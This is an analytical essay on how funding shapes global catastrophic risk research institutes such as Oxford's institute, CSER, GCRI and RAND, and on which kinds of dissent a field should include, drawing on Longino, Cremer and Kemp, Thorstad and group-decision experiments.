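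The Faculty may have had ordinary reasons for caution. It was a philosophy department responsible for a group that worked on pathogens and machine learning, and the group's staff would still have employment rights when the grants ran out. Without the Faculty's account, outsiders can't judge how much blame it deserves. But money wasn't the problem, since the institute lost the power to hire two years after it received its largest grant.

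Sandberg recommends the institute's contracts of two or three years because they let it take a chance on unusual people. Perhaps 30% of staff were offered a chance to stay when their first contract ended. This arrangement probably helped the institute find good researchers, but it also gave junior researchers who disagreed with a senior colleague a strong reason to keep quiet.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

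Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also began with private money. According to CSER, an early application to the European Research Council ranked highly but narrowly missed being funded. Private sponsors paid for that year's workshops, grant-writing and publicity instead.

Even the director's job later depended on a donor. The Future of Life Institute gave the centre $1 million, which let it fund the post for five years. According to the donor's page about the grant, *University of Cambridge*, the centre could not otherwise have recruited a director. CSER (2023) announced that the historian Matthew Connelly would start in July 2023. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist, took over in March 2025. Her Institute for Technology and Humanity profile, *Sonja Amadae*, describes her as tenured at the University of Helsinki, so her permanent post seems to be in another country.

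The centre is active in 2026. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae presents a free textbook on nuclear weapons that the centre produced with colleagues in Helsinki. The centre has done more than any other institute in the field to develop teaching. It planned to admit its first master's students in October 2025, to what a job advert called the first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. In September 2026 the University of Cambridge opened applications for a PhD in global risk and resilience that starts in October 2027.

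Degrees bring in fees and give a university its own reason to keep a centre open, but the teaching jobs are less secure than the degrees. The University of Cambridge's advert *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) offered three years of funding "in the first instance" for a post starting by September 2026. Unless the university finds more money, the post will end in 2029, before most of the first PhD students finish.

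### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American non-profit, shrank even though it had no faculty to obstruct it. Its team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022. Two left around the end of 2022, and in late 2024 co-founder Tony Barrett took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security. That left Seth Baum as the only member of the core team.

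Baum writes in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* that the institute had considered disbanding. He takes full responsibility for its small size, but adds that it had worked in a "siloed environment" where people were more interested in single risks than in comparing them. His explanation is plausible, since no established discipline or journal has much reason to support such comparisons, but the leaders of a poorly run institute might offer the same explanation.

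GCRI still publishes. On his website, Baum (2026) lists a March collection of articles on world peace and an August report on militaries he wrote with four colleagues. One person with outside collaborators can evidently produce a lot, though the institute would probably stop if he fell ill.

Baum has also used the freedom of a small non-profit to write a series of articles on American democracy, which he began in 2025. In July 2026 he called the Trump administration "a major problem", a criticism that a team under contract to that administration would find much harder to publish. He also criticised his own career, arguing that experts who advise officials directly leave out ordinary citizens.

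### RAND's assessment for the US government

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks. They assigned the work to a federally sponsored research centre that RAND operates. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*.

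The team knew its report would be read, which few GCR researchers can count on. According to the U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*, the bill also required the government to test its plans in a national exercise and recommend improvements to Congress. Scholars outside the field read the team's report too. Pielke, who writes about science policy, thought some of its conclusions important and one surprising.

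Congress chose the subject, however. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the assessment covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. A RAND researcher who thought fragile ports or food stores mattered more than any single hazard would have had to fit that concern into Congress's list.

The Act was still in force in 2026, but it requires a new report only every ten years, and RAND's staff can move to other projects in the meantime. Unless the government commissions more work, nobody is permanently responsible for updating the assessment, and its chapter on AI could be out of date well before the next report.

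### Other institutes that have grown or shrunk

GovAI, the AI governance team that left Oxford, has done well as an independent non-profit. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its most productive year for research. GovAI also took its largest group of year-long visitors and opened a London office. The Center on Long-Term Risk, another non-profit, had a harder year. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of the two successors left in August (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

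New organisations are small. One is the Odyssean Institute, a British charity that plans to combine models of civilisational collapse with citizens' assemblies (*Trustees’ Annual Report*, 2025). In 2023 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) was working with people at new organisations in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world, so the field has begun to spread beyond Britain and the United States.

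No single type of institute stands out as best in these cases. GovAI and GCRI are both independent, but GovAI works on a subject that donors and governments want to hear about. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* shows that a non-profit can last 80 years. The *Bulletin* has subscribers and more than 500,000 monthly readers on its free website, so many people would notice if it closed.

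### How money shapes research without instructions

A simple formula shows how much an institute depends on a few funders. If each funder's share of the budget is s, then:

effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of all s²)

An institute with two funders that each give half its money has an effective number of funders of two. The Oxford institute's early shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give about 2.3, if its private donors count as one funder. An institute that gets 80% from one foundation and 5% from each of four others has five funders but an effective number of only 1.5.

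Even this can overstate an institute's independence, because funders are often connected. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, helped found both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, and supplies most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By June 2022 that fund had given the Cambridge centre over $200,000 and GCRI nearly $450,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* and *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*. No reliable figure exists for each funder's share of the whole field's money, partly because universities and governments also pay for work that doesn't use the field's name.

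Funders can change which topics a field studies by choosing whom to support, even if no researcher changes their mind or is told what to study. Suppose 100 researchers work on AI risk and 100 on food after a catastrophe, all on three-year grants from one foundation. Each time the grants end, the foundation renews 60% of those for AI and 30% of those for food. After two rounds, 36 people still work on AI and 9 on food, so 80% of the remaining researchers work on AI. The foundation may be right to favor AI, but if it is wrong, the field has lost most of the people who could have pointed this out.

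Researchers also adjust their plans to suit funders before they apply. The page for Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three grants dated October 2026, totaling $250,000, all concerning the danger that AI or incidents in space could lead to nuclear conflict. The fund also considers whether a grant means working with "trusted partners". A researcher who wanted to study volcanoes might reasonably propose a project on nuclear hotlines instead, and a newcomer might not apply at all.

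Invitations can have a similar effect. The Global Challenges Foundation, which promotes better global governance, invited outside experts to write its latest report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025). The experts cover subjects from climate change to asteroids, and they all agree that the world needs better global governance. They may well be right, but a foundation with that aim is likely to invite people who share it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

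Medicine offers better evidence that funding affects conclusions. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Most GCR donors have nothing comparable to sell, so the effect may be smaller in their field. But some have a financial interest in AI. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, were both early investors in the AI company Anthropic.

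### The pressure that Cremer and Kemp reported

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, which criticised the field's methods and the values behind them. In a forum post, they reported that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of these reviewers because they seemed likely to be sceptical.

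Cremer said that some senior scholars tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared that criticism of leading effective altruists would cost them funding. She said that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. Some reviewers accused them of bad intentions or a lack of rigour, while others disagreed politely and improved the paper. Several people thanked them in private but did not want to be named.

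William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry about what the critics had gone through. He offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas or help critics in other ways. The offer was generous, but critics who accepted it would depend on the people they criticised.

Outsiders can't check much of this story, because the senior scholars are anonymous and have not given their side. Some may have thought the paper was poor. Referees in other fields tend to be harder on conclusions they dislike. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal referees versions of a psychology paper with the same methods but different results. They rated the methods worse when the results went against their own views. Hostile reviews alone are therefore weak evidence of pressure from funders.

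The fear of losing money is more specific to this field. A funder can cause it without doing anything, and may not even know about it. The fear didn't stop the paper, which readers have downloaded more than 4,400 times from its repository. An undated staff list, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, still includes Kemp. But he and Cremer went ahead with the paper. Critics who gave up left no paper to count, so finding out how many there were would take an anonymous survey.

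### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 it seemed the field might soon depend less on Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed a new Future Fund that promised well over $100 million to projects meant to improve the long-term future. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that they probably could not honour many of the grants. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

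Some grant recipients also had to worry that the bankruptcy administrators would try to reclaim their money. Effective Ventures, a group of effective altruist charities, agreed to return about $27 million. It is unclear how much of the total loss fell on GCR research, but the field lost a second large funder within a year of gaining it. Bankman-Fried was also a prominent effective altruist, so his fund was never as independent of the existing donors as its separate name suggested.

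The collapse gave Cremer's warnings a larger audience. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an essay for Vox, Cremer (2023) described existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by" effective altruists. In a forum thread that Griffes (2023) started about the essay, one reader thought it raised legitimate concerns but made a few unfair criticisms. Other effective altruists objected to her proposed reforms. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023), which interviewed her, links to a reply arguing that the movement does not own its donors' money and so cannot decide how they spend it.

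### Whether the field would exist without its donors

Defenders of the donors can fairly argue that much less research would exist without the donations. The European Research Council turned down the early Cambridge application. Oxford's institute started with James Martin's money and stayed small until larger grants arrived. Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and the Oxford institute had none of these when it began.

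The claim is too strong for the field as a whole. The Oxford institute had operated for about ten years before Open Philanthropy's first large grant, and the European Research Council later gave it €2 million. Scientists had studied pandemics and nuclear winter for decades before these donors appeared, although Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the recent research on nuclear winter. The donors also paid for much of the work that compares risks or studies extinction directly, which might have started much later without them.

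The argument also supports the critics' concern about independence. If only one funder will pay for a type of research, a researcher who offends that funder cannot get money for it elsewhere. A field can need protection from its donors' mistakes even when they deserve credit for building it.

### Safeguards for independence

An endowed post gives an individual researcher the most protection. The donor gives a lump sum, the university invests it, and the returns pay a salary indefinitely. An assistant professor at the top of the scale in the 2025 Cambridge advert would cost about £75,000 a year, including pension and taxes. A university that spends 4% of the fund each year would need about £1.9 million to endow one such post. The £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave to Oxford in 2018 could have endowed seven such posts.

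Endowing seven permanent posts might have been a poor use of money in 2018. The field was changing quickly, and a professor appointed to study one danger might keep studying it for thirty years after it stopped mattering. The university also has to agree to the posts, so an endowment gives little protection against a hostile faculty. Donors often influence a post's title, though they have much less influence after the appointment.

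Mixed funding spreads the risk across several donors. It works best if they have different interests and wouldn't all withdraw at once, so money from students, governments or an insurer adds more independence than money from a third foundation in the same movement. But support from the insurer Amlin came with work that was, in Sandberg's words, "not a natural fit" for the Oxford institute. Each extra funder also adds forms and deadlines, which a one-person institute can hardly manage.

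Disclosing funding is the easiest safeguard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, publishes its finances and lists its supporters in its *2025 Impact Report* (2026). Readers can then judge a report with its funding in mind, but disclosure can also make bias worse. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid some people to advise others on the value of a jar of coins, and paid them more when the others guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't fully correct for the exaggeration.

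Donors can also let outsiders choose the grants. A foundation could decide to spend $5 million on research into pandemics and volcanoes, then ask epidemiologists and volcanologists who receive none of its money to pick the projects. Applicants would no longer have to please the donor's staff. But panels of specialists often mark down research that crosses disciplines, so the foundation would need assessors who can judge how the parts of a project fit together. It would also have to accept some choices it dislikes.

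A partial lottery would reduce the panel's influence too. Since 2022 the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applications its assessors consider good enough. A GCR funder could try this with a tenth of its budget. It could later ask outside scientists to compare the results with those of its usual grants, without telling them how each project was selected.

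## Which dissent a field should include, and why

Funders and editors who want to support critics have to choose which ones. A volcanologist who thinks the field overestimates the risk of super-eruptions clearly deserves a hearing, and someone who thinks the Earth is flat does not. Most critics of GCR research are harder to judge. They may dispute a number, reject the ethics behind the field or doubt that the field should exist. Any of these can be dissent, which means reasoned disagreement with a community's dominant assumptions, methods or conclusions.

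### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that scientists need critics because data alone never settle which theory is right. For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A strategist who assumes that leaders weigh costs carefully will see this as evidence that deterrence works, while one who assumes that accidents start wars will attribute it to luck. Colleagues who share a strategist's assumption are unlikely to question it.

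Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets four conditions that a community must meet before its agreement counts as knowledge:

1. **Recognised venues.** People have public forums in which to criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. **Uptake.** Members do more than tolerate critics, and their beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
3. **Shared standards.** Critics can appeal to public standards to show that an objection matters to the community's goals.
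4. **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Agreement comes from discussion among all the relevant points of view, and not from political or economic power.

The equality is "tempered" because Longino doesn't think everyone should have equal authority on every subject regardless of their training or record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), people can also lose equal standing by failing to engage with or respond to criticism.

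The GCR field has venues for criticism, but outsiders may not find them. In 2024 *An Anthology of Global Risk*, one of the field's own books, included Cremer and Kemp's fundamental critique, *Democratising Risk*, as a 50-page chapter. Much of the argument about it took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, which few researchers from other fields, such as volcanologists, would read.

It is harder to judge how far the field has taken up dissenting work. Cremer and Kemp report that by May 2021 Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while the 2018 paper on "boring apocalypses" by Liu, Lauta and Maas had 24. They call the comparison imperfect. Even allowing for their greater age, Bostrom's papers averaged about 39 citations a year each, against 8 for the 2018 paper. But many researchers now study vulnerability and connected risks, as disaster researchers had urged,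 so criticism has changed some minds.

The field does worst on shared standards. Cremer complained that reviewers wanted far more evidence for the paper's case for democracy than the field had ever required for differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The reviewers may simply have found the case for democracy weaker, but without agreed standards for either claim, nobody can show who is right.

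Equality of authority is also doubtful, because most of the main centres have been in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and because critics fear offending a few donors.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, doubts that these conditions make a science more objective. She argues that Longino reduces objectivity to agreement by a community's own standards, which makes Longino's reason for wanting diversity political. The objection has some force for questions that nobody can test. But an agronomist who finds an error in a model of post-war harvests improves the model, even if the reason for including agronomists was political.

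The philosopher Justin Biddle objects that Longino's account assumes people are completely open to criticism, and that such people could criticise their own beliefs without help from others. Eigi (2015), in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity*, replies that even such people would need a community to do this. Eigi seems right, since people can't easily question an assumption they don't know they are making.

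### Cremer and Kemp's argument

Cremer and Kemp think the field has relied too heavily on one set of values, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives and digital minds. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some decisions, people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the very long-run future.

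Together these doctrines can make the far future outweigh almost everything else. Jason Matheny, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, gave a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humans stay on Earth. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today.

Their argument has five steps:

1. The techno-utopian approach has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers and shaped its best-known books.
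2. Its followers define existential risk partly as a threat to humanity's potential, so they have to decide which futures are valuable before they can identify a risk.
3. Most people probably don't share the values they use to decide.
4. These values, along with untested assumptions about technology, affect which risks researchers study and which policies they recommend. Some of those policies could be dangerous.
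5. The field should therefore study risks separately from the ethics of extinction, welcome other values and methods, and let citizens judge its policy advice.

Toby Ord tried to avoid the problem in the second step by leaving humanity's "potential" open. He proposed that people first make themselves safe from existential risk and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what they want from the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know they are safe from losing their potential until they have decided what it is. Their reply works for a future without advanced technology, because some people would welcome it and others would call it a catastrophe. It works less well for an asteroid impact that kills everyone, which would prevent nearly every future anyone could want.

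The evidence for the third step is thin. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90% of 760 respondents from a transhumanist association were men. Neither survey included the general public.

In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants saw a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. But most took the opposite view when told that the survivors' descendants would have an extremely good future. Longtermists and their critics can both use this result, because it suggests that people's first reaction isn't longtermist but that many will accept a longtermist conclusion when the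 future is described in certain ways.

For the fourth step, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2019 paper in which Bostrom asked what would happen if anyone could easily make a weapon of mass destruction. One of his answers was worldwide surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify such measures. They also cite a study in which countries that used more emergency powers after natural disasters had more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments may use more emergency powers when a response is already failing.

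### What defenders reply

Much of the field's work doesn't depend on any of the three doctrines. The median forecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, which in a population of eight billion means 80 million expected deaths. People can want to prevent those deaths without caring about digital minds in the year 10,000. *Remarks about longtermism*, a response to a similar critique by Émile Torres, argues that Torres confuses one kind of technological utopianism with longtermism itself, but grants that some early longtermists over-emphasised the utopian ideas.

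Cremer and Kemp anticipated part of this reply. They describe the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, a simplified picture that no single author has to match, and they agree that many moral theories treat extinction as bad. This narrows the dispute to the questions where the doctrines matter most: how a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity compares with one that kills everyone, and whether permanent technological stagnation counts as a catastrophe.

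Separating the science from the ethics is also difficult. A researcher who studies only extinction has already decided that it matters more than a permanent world dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and Longino would add that critics can expose a researcher's values but can't remove them all. Cremer and Kemp therefore make a stronger case for a wider range of values than for cleanly separating science from ethics.

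Critics also bring values that others can dispute. Cremer and Kemp write that someone who values virtue, freedom or equality might not abhor a long-term future without industry. A reader of their forum post found that future abhorrent because nearly half of all children might die in it. Other readers thought the paper covered too much and often asserted claims that it should have argued for. One defender replied that the paper was meant to show how values enter the analysis, not to refute the three doctrines.

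A better objection to the call for democracy, from the same thread, is that future generations can't vote. A citizens' assembly might refuse to pay for protection against a danger that will arrive after its members are dead. Critics have raised related objections to the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of "well-ordered science", in which research priorities match what a representative group would choose after hearing from experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they worry that whoever picks the experts can bias the result, and that a national decision affects people in other countries who had no say.

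Cremer and Kemp also argue that democratic groups make better judgements. They rely on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem behind the model is trivial and doesn't support such conclusions. Everyone in the model agrees on what makes a solution better and can recognise a better one, but people estimating the chance of extinction can't tell which estimate is better. The historical evidence that democracies prevent famines is more relevant, although no democracy has faced a worldwide crop failure.

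Defenders can make a good case for differential technological development as well. A ban on a dangerous technology fails if one capable country ignores it, while a better vaccine helps even when others cheat. This doesn't show that bans are hopeless, and people in the field have since called for something close to one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Cremer and Kemp still ask in the 2024 version of their chapter why the field rarely considers how to stop dangerous developments.

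### Critics of the estimates and the framing

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts more of the field's assumptions than Cremer and Kemp do and still reaches an awkward conclusion for it. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he begins with a simple model in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of humanity's future is then:

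v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of existential catastrophe this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, the future is worth five centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to six. If the risk is one in a thousand, removing it raises the value from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, so a higher risk doesn't make the work more valuable.

Defenders of the enormous values that Matheny's figure implies have to assume that the risk will soon fall very low and stay there. That could happen if people learn to control dangerous technologies or settle other planets. But the same defenders are pessimistic about the present century, so they need separate evidence for this optimistic forecast.

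Thorstad also argues in his blog series, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that many of the field's probability estimates have little evidence behind them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argued in 2024 that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to reason from, so a probability of extinction from AI is only a personal judgement and shouldn't guide policy. But governments have to base their decisions on something, and ignoring a risk because nobody can measure it amounts to treating it as very small.

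The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that false fears of catastrophe can be dangerous. His example was the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which helped to drive the arms race. Pinker is far more optimistic about technology than Cremer and Kemp, but all three worry that warnings of catastrophe could lead governments to do harm.

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue that writers on existential risk treat humanity as one threatened species and neglect how much more danger some communities face than others. For example, people on a low-lying atoll could lose their whole country to a rise in sea level that nobody would call a global catastrophe. This criticism gives researchers a reason to report who would die as well as how many, though it doesn't show that any estimate of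 extinction risk is wrong.

### When dissent harms research

Climate scientists have faced a more damaging kind of dissent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate research is open to challenge because its evidence comes from many disciplines, and opponents of limits on fossil fuels exploited this to spread doubt. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method to the tobacco industry. A tobacco company memo from 1969 read, "Doubt is our product." In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes found that most of the warming projections Exxon's own scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, although the company had stressed the uncertainties in public.

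Such campaigns can damage research as well as policy. In 2015 Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that climate scientists lost time answering a stream of unfounded objections, and that some became afraid to address certain topics or to state their conclusions as strongly as the evidence allowed. In 2005 a congressman demanded records from Michael Mann, who is known for a graph of past temperatures. Virginia's attorney general demanded emails and other documents from Mann's former university in 2010, and the state's supreme court rejected the demand two years later.

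Biddle and Leuschner hold that dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry when four things are all true:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenters' research breaks established scientific standards.
3. The dissenters accept risks to the public in order to spare producers, such as oil companies.
4. The risks to the public and to producers fall largely on different people.

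These conditions fit the climate campaigns well but are hard to apply to GCR research. Nearly every hypothesis in the field meets the first condition, since wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity would have very serious consequences. A critic such as Thorstad would therefore meet it simply by choosing the subject. The second condition gives critics little protection because the field has few established standards.

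The last two conditions are more useful. If an AI company paid for poor studies that played down the dangers of its products, it would gain from weak regulation while the public bore the risk. Thorstad gains nothing similar. But people who exaggerate a catastrophe can also harm others, for instance if a government adopts mass surveillance on their advice. A fair test would therefore apply the same conditions to both sides.

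Dissent can also do harm without an industry behind it. In *Inclusion and Objectivity*, Levisohn (2001) discusses Longino's theory using the example of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki drew on a small group of dissident scientists. The best known, Peter Duesberg, was a respected virologist who seems to have believed what he said. A 2008 study led by Pride Chigwedere estimated that more than 330,000 people died because South Africa delayed providing antiretroviral drugs.

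Other scientists had heard and answered Duesberg's argument long before a government based its treatment policy on it. Most of the harm came from that policy. A journal can therefore publish a dissenting paper without implying that a health ministry should act on it.

### Whether anyone can identify bad dissent

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone can reliably separate harmful dissent from the useful kind. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they examine tests based on bad faith, broken rules and unfair risks, and find problems with all of them. They also worry that attempts to silence bad dissent will discourage good critics and reduce public trust. They would rather build trust in scientists and openly debate the values behind policy.

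Bad faith is hard to prove and a poor guide to whether a claim is true. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the published temperature records, set up a project to recalculate them. A foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch gave it $150,000. Muller's team confirmed the warming, and in 2012 he wrote that humans had caused almost all of it. Anyone who judged the project by its funding or its founder's doubts would have wrongly expected more manufactured doubt.

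The GCR field has had its own arguments about good faith. Avital Balwit accused Torres of selective quotation in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*. Torres had quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but left out a qualification at the start of the sentence. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprinted Balwit's whole essay with corrections between the paragraphs, and pointed out that Balwit worked at the institute Bostrom ran. Readers can check the quotation against Bostrom's text, though they can't know either writer's motives.

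Broken rules are easier to see, but scientists sometimes learn from people who break them. In 1984 Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria he suspected of causing ulcers and developed an inflamed stomach. His experiment, with himself as the only participant, fell well short of normal standards, but it helped show that the bacteria could cause disease.

Even a fairly accurate test for manufactured doubt could flag more honest papers than dishonest ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 critical papers are manufactured doubt, and a test catches 8 of them but also flags 9 of the 90 honest papers. Climate scientists who received thousands of bad objections might accept that error rate. The GCR field gets so few serious critiques that it would do better to read them all.

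### Testing the criteria on three critics

De Melo-Martín and Intemann's doubts apply most strongly to a test used to silence people. An editor deciding how much time to give a critic needs less certainty. The table applies three criteria to Thorstad, who rejects many of the probabilities; to Cremer and Kemp, who reject the dominant values; and to a hypothetical epidemiologist who wants to close the GCR institutes and give their money to existing disciplines.

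| Critic | Good faith | Shared standards | Response to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the probabilities | Hardly matters, because readers can check the calculation | Uses the field's own methods | Good evidence that risk will soon fall would weaken the argument |
| Rejects the values | Disputed, but readers can check quotations | Shares rules of accuracy and argument, but not all the field's goals | Surveys can test claims about public opinion but can't show which values are right |
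| Rejects the field | Hard to separate from competition for money | Appeals to the standards of other sciences | A useful result that only a comparison of risks could produce would count against the critic |

The test of good faith makes little difference in any of the three cases. A critic like Thorstad easily passes the other two tests, and the field has the most to gain from such critics because they can find errors that its members will recognise as errors.

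Judging critics of the field's values takes more care. They can respond to an objection without conceding it, as Torres did at length, so an editor should ask whether they have addressed the objection rather than whether they have changed their minds. Shared standards are also a dangerous test if the field's leaders define them. If "relevant" means "helps to protect humanity's long-term potential", no criticism of that goal can count as relevant. Longino avoids this problem by letting people challenge any standard as long as they hold some others fixed.

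An epidemiologist who rejects the field's goals but accepts ordinary standards of evidence can still challenge its work. She might argue that epidemiologists have never learned anything from comparing pandemics with asteroids. Researchers in the field could point to work on emergency food, which applies to several kinds of catastrophe. Without such examples, she would have a good case. A global catastrophic risk institute doesn't have to hire her, any more than a theology faculty has to hire someone who wants to abolish theology, but it would be wise to ask her to review its work.

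Funders face a harder choice because they can't pay for everyone. One reader of Cremer and Kemp's post thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Others replied that this would give funders dictatorial power, and that it is hard to tell bad work from work one disagrees with. Another pointed out that nobody should fund instructions for a biological weapon. That is a good reason to restrict such instructions but not arguments, and none of the critics here has published instructions of that kind.

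According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks a scientific community acts irrationally if it drops a theory that explains something no rival can. Researchers who studied vulnerability could explain dangers that a ranking by eruption size would miss, such as moderate eruptions near shipping lanes. That gave the field another reason to support their approach, even while most of its members preferred to study one hazard at a time.

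Critics who keep repeating an answered objection without adding anything new can't expect a fresh reply each time. The same rule has to apply to insiders. If a GCR researcher keeps citing the 1990 super-eruption estimate after a volcanologist has explained what is wrong with it, an outsider who has read the later papers has a stronger claim to be heard on eruptions.

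## Ways to give dissent a place in forums and reports

An outsider who has read the latest research on eruptions may deserve a hearing, but someone has to arrange it. An institute could ask a staff member to argue the outsider's case, or put the outsider and a GCR researcher on a joint project. A journal could print the criticism next to the paper it addresses, and a foundation could offer a prize for criticism. Psychologists and forecasters have tested the first two options fairly well, but there is much less evidence on the other two.

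### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

The easiest option is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against a proposal. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to look for faults in each candidate for sainthood.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that role-playing can replace real disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes two experiments that compared them. In the first, groups of four decided how much compensation an injured person should get, and everyone initially favoured a low award. Partitions separated the participants, who communicated by computer, so the experimenters could send each of them scripted messages that appeared to come from the other three.

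Some participants read that everyone agreed with them. Others read that one person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants who faced a real dissenter then considered both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

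The second experiment used a management problem and three versions of the devil's advocate. In one version, everybody knew that the advocate believed the position she had been asked to argue. Participants still produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they faced a dissenter who had not been asked to play a part. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone who is acting, because they can't change an actor's mind.

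More thoughts and solutions don't necessarily lead to a better decision. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) measured decisions directly by asking groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. A group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

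| Group members before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and they mentioned more of the relevant facts. One unanimous group chose its pilot without discussing any facts. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

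The improvement from 7% to 26% was only just statistically significant, so its true size is uncertain. The students also knew that their problem had a right answer, which they could recognise once they had the facts. A panel estimating the chance of human extinction has no such answer, but its members may still know different things and forget to mention them.

Devil's advocates can improve people's judgement, but real dissent seems to work better. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

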